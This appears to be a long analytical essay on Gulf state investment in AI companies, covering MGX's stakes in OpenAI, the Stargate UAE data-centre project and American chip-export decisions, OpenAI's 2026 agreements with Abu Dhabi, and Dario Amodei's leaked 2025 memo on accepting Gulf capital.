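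A more exact figure is not available. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, noted that the amount MGX invested was undisclosed and that some of the money came through special purpose vehicles, companies set up to pool several backers' money for a single purchase. This structure makes it harder for outsiders to tell who owns what.

OpenAI discouraged investors in this round from backing rivals such as Anthropic and xAI, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. MGX later invested in both. It is not clear whether MGX had ever agreed to OpenAI's request.

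MGX's next commitment was to Stargate, a company that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025 to build AI data centres in the United States. They planned to spend $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion. In its announcement, OpenAI named SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX as the initial equity funders but did not give the split. Unlike MGX's purchases of OpenAI shares, this was an investment in infrastructure alongside OpenAI. Stargate also reversed the direction of Altman's earlier plan, because Emirati money would now pay for computing capacity in the United States. Anthropic favoured this kind of foreign investment in its April 2025 comment on the chip rule. In May 2025, OpenAI and G42 also announced a Stargate site in Abu Dhabi.

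Two months after the American announcement, OpenAI said it was raising $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). The evidence on whether MGX took part is mixed. Wamda's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale* mentions preliminary talks between Altman and Abu Dhabi about investment through MGX, and the talks reportedly paused in February 2025. That would be slight evidence against MGX having joined in March. However, MGX described its 2026 purchase as its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, which implies six investments in total. If the first was in October 2024, the share deals in which MGX clearly took part account for only three of the six, and the $40 billion round could be one of the others.

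In October 2025, investors bought $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares, matching the total of the deal a year earlier. Wamda lists MGX among the lead buyers, with Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer and T. Rowe Price. This was a secondary sale, so the money went to existing shareholders, and the two deals together raised $6.6 billion for OpenAI, not $13.2 billion. OpenAI did benefit indirectly, since employees who can sell some shares have less reason to leave. Its valuation had more than tripled since the earlier deal, so $6.6 billion bought about 1.3% of the company instead of 4.2%.

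A week before the $122 billion round of March 2026 closed, OpenAI told Bloomberg that MGX and four of the other firms later listed as co-leads would co-lead an additional financing, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) put at about $10 billion. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of the full round listed MGX as a co-lead with SoftBank, Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price. MGX's board described its role in the same way, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI*. Here, too, the co-lead title is not evidence that MGX supplied a large part of the $122 billion.

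Most of the rest of the $122 billion round came from companies that do business with OpenAI. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Of Amazon's money, $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The other $12 billion in the round came from investment firms and wealthy individuals, according to heise online's *Record Funding*. OpenAI said that individuals had supplied more than $3 billion through banks, so MGX, the other co-leads and a long list of institutions must together have invested less than $9 billion of it. A $9 billion investment would have been worth about 1% of OpenAI.

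MGX has not published its total holding in OpenAI, and the total cannot be calculated from these limits on single deals. The limits do suggest that if MGX has much influence, it is unlikely to come from the size of any one purchase. MGX may matter to OpenAI in other ways because it has invested six times, and especially because its chairman also controls a data-centre partner.

### What OpenAI told the public about its investors

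OpenAI announced the 2024 round in *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024), where it thanked its investors without naming any. The public learned of MGX's participation from the press. OpenAI said that it would spend the money on research, computing capacity and tools, and that it looked forward to working with partners including "the U.S. and allied governments".

By 2026 OpenAI was willing to name MGX, but it still gave no reason for choosing it. The announcement lists the fund as a co-lead, between D. E. Shaw Ventures and TPG, without mentioning that the Abu Dhabi state backs it. OpenAI presented its many investors as evidence of "deep conviction across global capital" and described the sale of shares to individuals as a way to let more people gain from AI. It called its growth "commercial scale" and "mission scale" in the same sentence. This account implies that money serves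 the mission by putting AI in more people's hands, regardless of who provides it.

That differs considerably from the mission OpenAI first described. In its 2016 and 2017 filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its Charter, OpenAI already allowed for the need to raise large sums, but it also made a promise about conflicts of interest. In the 2026 announcement, OpenAI did not explain how it had applied that promise to MGX or any other investor.

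Altman had made the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI a public cause. He told Axios in July 2024 that the democratic world needed to win, and by September OpenAI was in talks with MGX about the October round. He came closest to linking that contest to Abu Dhabi's investment when he privately warned the White House about losing the UAE to China, but that argument was about infrastructure. OpenAI could have publicly defended the investment on similar grounds, for example by arguing that a minority stake would tie Abu Dhabi to American technology without giving it control. Neither funding announcement contains such an argument, though few companies explain in these announcements why they accepted a particular shareholder.

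## Stargate UAE and OpenAI's work for the Abu Dhabi government

OpenAI gave a political reason for building in Abu Dhabi, though it gave none for selling shares to MGX. In May 2025 it agreed to help run a large computing cluster there, under a programme that OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described as "rooted in democratic values". In November 2026 Altman was in Abu Dhabi to sign agreements for the emirate's government, its oil company and Mubadala to use OpenAI's models. At the time, OpenAI was also asking the UAE's state funds for billions of dollars.

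### The May 2025 agreement

The US and UAE governments unveiled plans for a UAE–US AI Campus with five gigawatts of data-centre capacity on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. G42 would lead a consortium with American partners and start with one gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The governments said they would jointly regulate access to the computing power and reserve it for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

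A week later, six companies announced that the first gigawatt would be Stargate UAE. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), a notice on the UAE president's website. Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, and Cisco would provide networking and security. SoftBank was also a partner, with no stated role. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026.

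G42 is developing the campus through its data-centre company, Khazna. But neither announcement identifies the owner of the chips, the length of the operators' contract, or the amount of capacity OpenAI has promised to buy. Those terms would determine who can order the machines switched off and who bears the loss if that happens.

An advanced Nvidia chip needs roughly two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, so 200 megawatts can run about 100,000 chips and a gigawatt about 500,000. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated that the whole campus could hold 2.5 million chips.

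OpenAI said the agreement involved "dual investments", with the UAE putting money into Stargate's American sites as well as the Abu Dhabi cluster. The White House said the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It is hard to tell how much of this investment was new, because OpenAI did not give an amount and MGX had already agreed in January to fund the American Stargate project.

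OpenAI also said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide" and would use OpenAI's tools in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport. Some outlets took this to mean that every resident would get a paid subscription for free, which OpenAI did not promise in the announcement.

Stargate UAE was the first project of OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help foreign governments build data centres and adopt OpenAI's products. The company initially wanted ten such partnerships. When it launched the programme earlier that month, OpenAI defined democratic AI as including people's freedom to choose how they use AI, free competition, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. But OpenAI said nothing in its Stargate UAE announcement about how it would keep its tools from strengthening the Emirati government's hold on power.

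OpenAI hoped that the partnerships would form "a globally distributed, democratically powered AI network". The phrase makes most sense if the democracy is the United States, which supplies the technology and has to approve its export. On that reading, OpenAI was describing whose technology would spread, not how Emiratis are governed. Altman had set a stricter standard in his 2024 article, where he warned about governments using AI to spy on their own citizens.

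### The American export decisions

Under the October 2023 rules, the companies needed export licences from Washington to fill the site with chips. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the rule Anthropic defended that April.

The rule divided countries into three groups. The United States' 18 closest partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. The remaining countries, including the UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, each had a basic allowance of about 50,000 chips through 2027. Large American cloud companies could apply to exceed it, but an approved company could keep no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of these countries. These limits allowed a sizeable American-run data centre in Abu Dhabi, but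 a five-gigawatt campus would have been very hard to fit within them.

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May, the day the presidents unveiled the campus. Officials said that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by treating them as second-tier. The older licensing requirement still restricted the UAE's chip purchases, but officials could now negotiate the quantities without a published ceiling.

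Reuters reported that week on a preliminary deal to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies building in the country the rest. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to a later Reuters report reprinted in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

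The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved Nvidia sales to the UAE worth several billion dollars, but none to G42 yet. In November the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, and gave HUMAIN, the Saudi state's AI company, the same allowance. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department called rigorous but did not publish in detail. At two kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use 70 megawatts, about a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage. Chips for the remaining capacity would need other licences, such as those for American operators.

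### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both G42 and MGX, was also doing business with President Trump's family. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that an investment company he backed had agreed, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. World Liberty is a cryptocurrency company founded by members of the Trump family and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy. The buyer paid half at once, and $187 million of that went to Trump family companies. Two senior G42 figures joined World Liberty's board.

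MGX became a large customer of World Liberty. It had agreed to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and on 1 May 2025 Zach Witkoff, the envoy's son, announced that MGX would pay in USD1, a digital coin that World Liberty issues and promises to redeem for one dollar. The issuer of such a coin receives a dollar for each one and can keep the interest on that money. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year while the coins stayed in circulation.

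World Liberty denied that the sale of its shares had anything to do with chips, and said neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had taken part in it. The White House said Trump had no conflict of interest. Trump told reporters that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business.

New York Times reporters investigated the chip and coin deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that either was explicitly offered in return for the other. The Trump administration had other reasons to approve exports to the UAE, and the Biden administration had also allowed some. Still, a president whose family has just received $187 million from one side of a negotiation will struggle to show that he judged it on the merits. No public evidence connects OpenAI to the payments, but its Abu Dhabi site depends on permissions from that negotiation, which a later administration might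 review.

### Tying the UAE to American technology

Supporters defended the deal mainly as a way to compete with China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, warned, much as Altman did, that the Gulf states would turn to Huawei if the United States refused to supply chips. This argument has some force over the long run, because switching software and staff to another maker's chips is expensive, so a country that starts with Chinese equipment may well keep it.

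The argument was much weaker for 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the administration's export-control office, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Abu Dhabi had just negotiated for 500,000 American chips a year. Kessler's estimate supported a similar point that Amodei and Pottinger had made in January. Washington could probably have asked for stricter terms without losing Abu Dhabi as a customer.

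Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 is the best-documented example of such terms. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies signed a binding assurance agreement that they had worked out with the US and UAE governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Smith told Reuters that G42 would have to check who was using Microsoft's technology and stop Chinese companies from using it to train AI models. If G42 broke the agreement, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London.

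These commitments are real, and they may have changed G42's behaviour more than refusing to deal with it would have. But a contract between two companies leaves enforcement to Microsoft, which earns money from the partnership and might hesitate to accuse G42 of a breach. Arbitration is also slow and begins only after the harm is done. An arbitrator can make G42 pay for a leak but cannot recover copied files. The terms also dealt mostly with China and gave Emirati citizens no protection against their own government.

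The other main argument for the site was electricity. Pilz, Mahmood and Heim (2025), in RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, projected that AI data centres worldwide could need 68 gigawatts by 2027. They warned that American companies might move abroad if they could not get enough power at home, which would weaken the American lead in computing and make theft easier. They wanted the United States to remove its own bottlenecks, a conclusion Anthropic had also reached.

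Abu Dhabi has nuclear, solar and gas power, and its government can approve a site quickly. But the full five-gigawatt campus would strain its electricity supply. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the campus could consume the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current demand. Running at five gigawatts all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours. Stargate UAE accounts for one gigawatt of the campus, compared with the ten gigawatts that OpenAI and its partners had planned for the American Stargate project. It might give OpenAI some capacity sooner, but it could not replace construction in the United States.

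### Theft, seizure and leverage

The danger the site would pose depends partly on whether OpenAI uses it for training or inference. In its announcement, the UAE promised "low latency inferencing", meaning quick replies to users nearby, and OpenAI said the site could serve an area within 2,000 miles that is home to up to half the world's population. Both descriptions suggest inference, but neither rules out training, and GB300 chips can do both.

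Someone who broke into a training cluster could take unfinished versions of the next model, along with the code and methods used to make it. The host country could delay that model by months if it shut the cluster down. An inference site holds fewer secrets, and OpenAI could send its users' requests elsewhere if it had spare capacity. But a model's weights could still be stolen from an inference site, because the machines need a copy to run the model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying for its training and could strip out its safeguards.

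RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from ordinary hacking to bribing staff and gaining physical access to the machines. It defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. According to the report, a lab would need years of work and help from the government to reach that level. The analysis applies to American data centres too, but in Abu Dhabi the host government also controls the police, the border and the residence permits of most of the people who work in the building. Encryption and locked server cages would make theft harder, but OpenAI has not published the security design for Stargate UAE.

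Diversion is the risk that Chinese companies end up using the chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In reply to such worries about the Gulf, Sacks said that modern server racks weigh about two tons, so an inspector could simply visit the data centre and count them.

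He was probably right about a large site that an American company runs, since smugglers would find it easier to use small orders and shell companies. But counting racks does not show who is using them. A Chinese company could rent the chips over the internet through a front company without moving a machine. Only checks on customers can catch that, so the terms Microsoft negotiated and the promise to reserve the campus for approved providers matter more than the weight of the equipment.

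The UAE could also seize the site or threaten to interfere with it. An outright seizure seems unlikely because the country relies on American forces and weapons for its defence, and the chips would lose much of their value without Nvidia's software, spare parts and new models. Quiet pressure would be less risky. If Congress were considering limits on arms sales to the UAE over its reported support for a militia in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies, Emirati officials could delay permits or power connections for the next phase without making any threat. That might be enough to bring OpenAI and its partners to Washington to ask Congress to hold off.

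In *The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy* (2024), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace favoured trading American technology for concessions from the Gulf states, but warned against relying on them for the most important computing. In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), Janet Egan of CNAS also recommended building computing infrastructure abroad with partners, under security conditions. Stargate UAE could fairly be judged on its size, use and security terms, but only its size is public.

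The United States also has leverage over the UAE because it can withhold licences for the next batch of chips. This leverage is greatest while most of the campus is unbuilt. Each completed phase leaves fewer licences to withhold and strengthens the UAE's bargaining position.

### War and construction

The first attacks on data centres in the region came from Iran, whereas most of this debate was about what the host government or China might do. After American and Israeli airstrikes began a war in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Six months later Amazon's cloud services in the region were still not back to normal, The Straits Times reported.

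Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name in April and released a video with a map of its supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. The American partnership may protect the site from some dangers, but it also made the site a target in this war.

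Emirati officials began to redesign the campus. Four of Reuters' sources expected the later phases to become a network of data centres around the country instead of a single ten-square-mile site. Officials were considering underground buildings, and chambers inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. They were also planning drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and backup power. The first gigawatt was already a $30 billion project, and Reuters could not establish what the new plan would cost or how close it was to approval.

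Spreading the data centres out limits the damage one missile strike can do, but it could make other kinds of security harder because each site needs its own guards, inspectors and trusted staff. The plan for military data suggests that the Emirati armed forces may use some of the wider campus, although nothing in the report links that data to OpenAI's cluster.

G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI said it was making "good progress". Work on the first phase continued. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf data centre projects press ahead despite the risks of war* (2026) reported that state-backed companies had kept building after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war. In Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN was still planning more than six gigawatts and was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centres.

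TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that in June the developers still expected the first phase to be running by the end of the year. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that by early December Khazna had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the buildings were just entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and computing equipment before customers use it, and that crews were preparing to start the next phase. So a fifth of Stargate UAE, or 4% of the planned campus, was built but not yet in service, which was close to schedule for a project in a country under missile attack.

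### The agreements of 2 November 2026

OpenAI could work for the Abu Dhabi government before the new site was ready. On 2 November 2026, Altman met the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled, who then watched the signing of four agreements. The fullest account is a report by the state news agency WAM, published in Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

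The agreement with the emirate's government covers permits and certificates. Officials first turn policies and regulations into a form that software can read. The AI system then checks an application against those rules and gives the official an assessment that cites the relevant rule for each finding. The official makes the decision. Stanciuc (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, that Abu Dhabi's food safety authority was already using the system for food imports when the parties signed.

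Checking food imports this way is largely unobjectionable. An assessment that cites its rule is easier to challenge than an official's unexplained refusal. It is harder to judge how much the human decision adds, since a busy official may approve whatever the system recommends. The method would also work for residence permits or licences to hold public meetings, where the rules may be repressive and applying them faster and more consistently would be no improvement. No such use has been announced.

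ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, agreed to use OpenAI's models across its operations, including for investment and commercial decisions. Mubadala agreed to use them to find investments and assess their risks. A Mubadala subsidiary bought shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, in the FTX sale, so Mubadala's analysts could conceivably ask OpenAI's models about Anthropic.

G42 is involved in three of the four agreements through its subsidiary Inception42, which signed the ADNOC and Mubadala agreements alongside OpenAI. Inception42 also signed a five-year agreement to promote OpenAI's models in government, business and education across the UAE and to build products with OpenAI for large organisations. Through this last agreement, G42, which is chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, will help decide how Emirati ministries and schools use OpenAI's technology.

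OpenAI's usage policies restrict surveillance, but the company could detect less misuse when a local partner handles the customers or local machines process their data. The contracts could prevent this if they give OpenAI the right to monitor use and cut off a ministry that breaks the rules. The parties have not published the contracts.

Running models on machines in the UAE also affects their security. According to Gulf News, the permit system runs on processors in data centres inside the country, and ADNOC's will too. Since a model can run only where its weights are, OpenAI had evidently placed the weights of at least one model in the UAE before Stargate UAE opened. The announcement does not identify the model or the data centre, so outsiders cannot tell whether a thief would get OpenAI's best model or an older one.

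### The fundraising talks

Altman had visited Abu Dhabi in January to discuss a funding round of at least $50 billion with some of the emirate's leading state funds, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). OpenAI closed its $122 billion round in March.

By early October OpenAI was in talks for another $30 billion with MGX, other UAE funds and the American investment firm BlackRock (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). It had hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but some investors resisted, and by late October it was seeking $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money. Emirati investors were leading the round with Coatue, an American investment firm, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). On 22 October OpenAI told investors that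 it wanted signatures by the end of the following week.

That deadline fell just before Altman met the crown prince on 2 November. The next day, Lee (2026) noted in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing a round of $20 billion to $30 billion. On 6 November OpenAI closed the first $11 billion, with MGX and SoftBank taking part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

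The same day, the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost relayed reports that a group of Emirati investors including MGX had committed several billion dollars (*UAE investor group to become largest investor in OpenAI's new round*). SoftBank and Coatue were discussing only hundreds of millions each. By then OpenAI had cut the round to at most $20 billion, in two parts. The whole $11 billion would buy a little under 0.9% of the company, so the Emirati group's new stake was small. But its share of the round was apparently large, and OpenAI would have struggled to replace that money quickly.

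These dates show that OpenAI was negotiating with the same small group of people as investors, customers and distributors. MGX was deciding whether to buy more shares while its two founders, Mubadala and G42, were signing up to use and distribute OpenAI's models. OpenAI had a clear motive to please them because its other investors were hesitating over the price.

The dates do not show that the funds made the investment conditional on the agreements, or that OpenAI offered Abu Dhabi better terms than other customers get. The four agreements follow naturally from the May 2025 announcement, in which OpenAI had already promised to help the UAE use its tools in government, energy and education. The permit pilot was already running before the ceremony. Any company selling software to governments would want these customers. MGX had also invested in OpenAI repeatedly before the agreements existed,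 which suggests it did not need them as an inducement.

No clause connecting the contracts has come to light, nor has an unusual discount or a service that OpenAI refused Abu Dhabi until it needed the money. Any of these would be better evidence of a link. CNBC's reporting, which Dina summarises, is more suggestive. One person said that OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE alongside the funding, but did not say that either deal depended on the other. Even so, if OpenAI wanted to refuse a site on security grounds, or to press G42 about how a ministry was using its models, it would have to do so while asking G42's chairman for money.

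## The leaked Anthropic memo of July 2025 and its argument

On Sunday 20 July 2025, Dario Amodei sent Anthropic's staff a Slack message explaining in some detail why the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He also gave several points against the decision. He was writing only for employees, but WIRED obtained the message and published excerpts that month. OpenAI had sold shares to MGX nine months earlier without giving a public reason.

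Nobody has published the full text. The other articles that quote the memo all rely on WIRED as their only source, including Oladimeji's, which appeared three days after Amodei sent the message. WIRED's journalists chose which passages to print, so a safeguard that Amodei seems to have left out may be in the unpublished text.

### The argument in six steps

Amodei was explaining a decision to colleagues and did not number his points, but his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

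1. Gulf investors have a very large amount of capital, "easily $100B or more".
2. Access to that capital would help Anthropic greatly, and without it staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder".
3. The main danger in dealing with authoritarian governments is handing them the AI supply chain, such as advanced chips and large training clusters. Selling them shares does not do this.
4. A narrow, purely financial investment, which brings the investor returns but no control, data centre or other concession, avoids most of the leverage the investor might otherwise gain.
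5. Anthropic wanted to stop the whole industry from drawing closer to the Gulf. That effort failed and rivals went further, which left Anthropic at a disadvantage.
6. Anthropic should therefore take whatever money it can get without further concessions, and refuse if the investors ask for more.

Amodei conceded four drawbacks. The investment would probably enrich "dictators". The investors would gain some soft power, because Anthropic would hope for more of their money in later rounds. Standards across the industry could erode as each company followed the others. Finally, people would accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. According to The American Bazaar, he ended the message by writing that the decision, like many others, had downsides but was right overall.

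Amodei was weighing costs against benefits, so a critic cannot refute him just by naming a cost, especially one he had already named. The critic would have to show that the benefits are smaller than he thought, or that the costs are larger or harder to contain.

### What the money was for

The $100 billion figure is a plausible estimate of what Gulf investors could put into AI, since Mubadala and QIA alone manage about $900 billion or more, but it is much too high for what Anthropic could raise from them. *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports that Anthropic had raised nearly $20 billion from all its investors by the summer of 2025, including $8 billion from Amazon and $3 billion from Google. It was then negotiating a round that might reach $5 billion. Amodei himself guessed that the Gulf would supply "many billions" without extra conditions.

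He wrote that keeping up without the money would be much harder, but not that Anthropic would fall behind. He sounded more confident in an interview with Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), that premiered ten days after the memo. On whether a company with $20 billion could compete against $100 billion, he answered "basically yes", saying Anthropic had more talented staff for its size. He expected its data centres to be roughly as large as its rivals'. The two statements are compatible, since a company can expect to keep up and still find it hard, but he gave the public reasons Anthropic could manage with less capital after telling employees why it needed more.

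Even if the need was real, the argument also assumes that the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Amodei defended this assumption in the interview with his idea of a "race to the top", in which a commercially strong lab adopts a good practice and employees at other labs use its example to persuade their own leaders. He cited Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties the training and release of models to their measured dangers. Anthropic published the first such policy, and he said this gave people at other companies "permission" to argue for one.

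Remmelt Ellen rejects this premise in *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*. Ellen, a critic of the large AI labs who has worked with young safety researchers, argues that Anthropic's founders sped up AI development, first at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor, and that no safety work they did could compensate. He describes his essay as a case against the company and not a balanced analysis. If he is right, giving Anthropic more capital is harmful, whoever supplies it. A reader who agrees with Ellen can accept everything Amodei wrote about the Gulf's wealth and still reject Amodei's conclusion. Much of the disagreement over the memo is about whether Anthropic should be trying to stay at the frontier at all.

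### Why Amodei treated shares differently from chips

Amodei gave the same reason for opposing large training clusters in the Middle East and sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fit American limits on exports to China. He thought that AI would probably become the most powerful technology in the world, and that an authoritarian government that controlled part of its supply chain could use it for "military dominance" or to gain leverage over democracies.

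Selling shares does not create this danger in the same way as selling chips, and on this point Amodei's reasoning holds up well. A government with 100,000 advanced chips can train models on them, or threaten to switch them off while someone else is using them. A 1% stake in Anthropic gives it a claim on the company's future value, which it cannot use to train anything. The government could sell the shares and spend the profit on chips, but it would still need American export licences, and lack of money never kept Abu Dhabi from buying more chips.

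The memo's argument is weaker when applied to the people who live under these governments. Its passage on the supply chain covers only the threat to democracies, not the abuse of citizens that had also worried Amodei in his 2024 essay. Profits from Anthropic shares would add a little to the wealth of already rich rulers, so the effect on their citizens is probably small. Selling AI services to the same governments could affect citizens much more directly.

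Amodei was more relaxed about selling services to the region. He wrote that Anthropic was interested in doing so and called it a "pure positive". The American Bazaar quotes him citing better health and economic development as benefits. His conditions were that Anthropic would not build data centres there and would enforce its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models.

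Amodei conceded a downside to selling shares but none to selling services, even though a customer gets to use the model and a shareholder gets only money. Officials could use the model for surveillance, so selling services is a "pure positive" only if enforcement almost never fails. He made enforcement a condition but did not count the risk of its failure as a downside.

### A purely financial stake and the plan to hold firm

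Anthropic had already kept one large shareholder out of its decisions. In the July interview, Amodei recalled that people had warned him Sam Bankman-Fried was hard to work with, so he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and no board seat. FTX's stake was 13.56% of the company, according to Kantrowitz. An investor can evidently hold a stake that large without having a say in how the company is run.

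Soft power is harder to deal with because it comes from outside the contract. Amodei wrote that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could make it "a bit harder to resist these things in the future". He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest possible investments without agreeing to some of "these other things". He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could get without agreeing to them and then "hold firm if they ask".

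The plan is consistent with the worry as long as Anthropic is willing to accept less money. For example, if the Gulf funds offered $10 billion without conditions, or $30 billion if Anthropic trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, Anthropic could take the $10 billion and give up the other $20 billion.

The plan is hard to reconcile with Amodei's reason for seeking Gulf capital, which was that rivals were gaining an advantage from closer ties with the region. In this example, a rival that accepts the conditions gets three times as much as Anthropic. If $10 billion is enough to keep up with that rival, the closer ties were worth less than Amodei feared. If it is not enough, Anthropic will face the same pressure again when the money runs out, and the conditional offer will still be available. He could reasonably have hoped that the smaller sum would narrow the gap until revenue closed it, but that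 would depend much more on how fast Anthropic grew than on how firmly it refused conditions.

Refusing Gulf money also becomes harder over time. Before the first investment, Anthropic would be forgoing money it has never had. Two years later, it may have signed long contracts for chips on the assumption that the same funds will invest again. Refusing then would leave a budget shortfall, and other investors may ask why an existing shareholder has dropped out. Amodei's remark about future rounds shows that he understood this. The excerpts contain an intention to resist this pressure, but no cap on the Gulf's total share, no list of concessions that Anthropic would never make, and no outsider who would check. Such commitments would have made it harder for Anthropic to change its mind later.

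The words "if they ask" also leave a gap. A fund that wants a data centre has to ask for one, and Anthropic can decline. But someone drafting Anthropic's comments on chip exports might soften a sentence about the UAE because a funding round is about to close, even if no investor has asked for the change. A rule about how to answer requests does not cover this kind of influence, which one would expect from a promise that Amodei himself called implicit.

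There was some evidence that Amodei could keep to a rule under pressure from competitors. When Meta offered AI researchers enormous pay that summer, he told Anthropic's staff that the company would not break its pay scale to match individual offers. He said in the interview that Anthropic had lost far fewer people than other companies, so the example is encouraging, but by his account the rule was easy to keep. In *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, Kurko (2025) doubted that Amodei could maintain his standards on Gulf money without falling behind his competitors. That doubt was reasonable when Amodei wrote the memo, though whether he succeeded depends on what Anthropic did later.

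### The failed collective ban

Amodei blamed the situation on a "race to the bottom", in which companies gained an advantage by deepening their involvement in the Middle East. He wrote that, "having failed to prevent that dynamic at the collective level", Anthropic was now stuck with it as an individual company. In *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*, Tangermann took this as an accusation that the United States had failed. The sentence reads more naturally as an admission that Anthropic had tried and failed to get a common rule.

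Anthropic had been trying to influence Washington. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, a newsletter issue from the week of the leak, reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, against OpenAI's $620,000. The totals cover every subject, so they do not show how much of the lobbying concerned the Gulf. In the same quarter, Anthropic's competitors were pursuing ties with the Gulf. Sam Altman and Elon Musk accompanied President Trump on his Middle East tour in May, as Kurko noted, but nobody from Anthropic did. Even the cloud business of Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, made a deal with the Saudi AI company HUMAIN.

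In the memo, Amodei argued that it is consistent to want a rule that binds everyone and then, once the rule has failed and everyone else is doing what it would have banned, to reluctantly do the same. People often behave this way without being hypocrites. A shopkeeper might vote for a law closing every shop on Sundays, lose the vote, and open on Sundays because the shop across the street does.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Two labs each decide whether to take Gulf money, and a higher number means a better outcome for that lab.

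| | Lab B refuses | Lab B takes the money |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A refuses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A takes the money | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If only one lab takes the money, it gains an advantage over the other. If both take it, neither gains an advantage and both have a new investor to please, so each is worse off than if both had refused.

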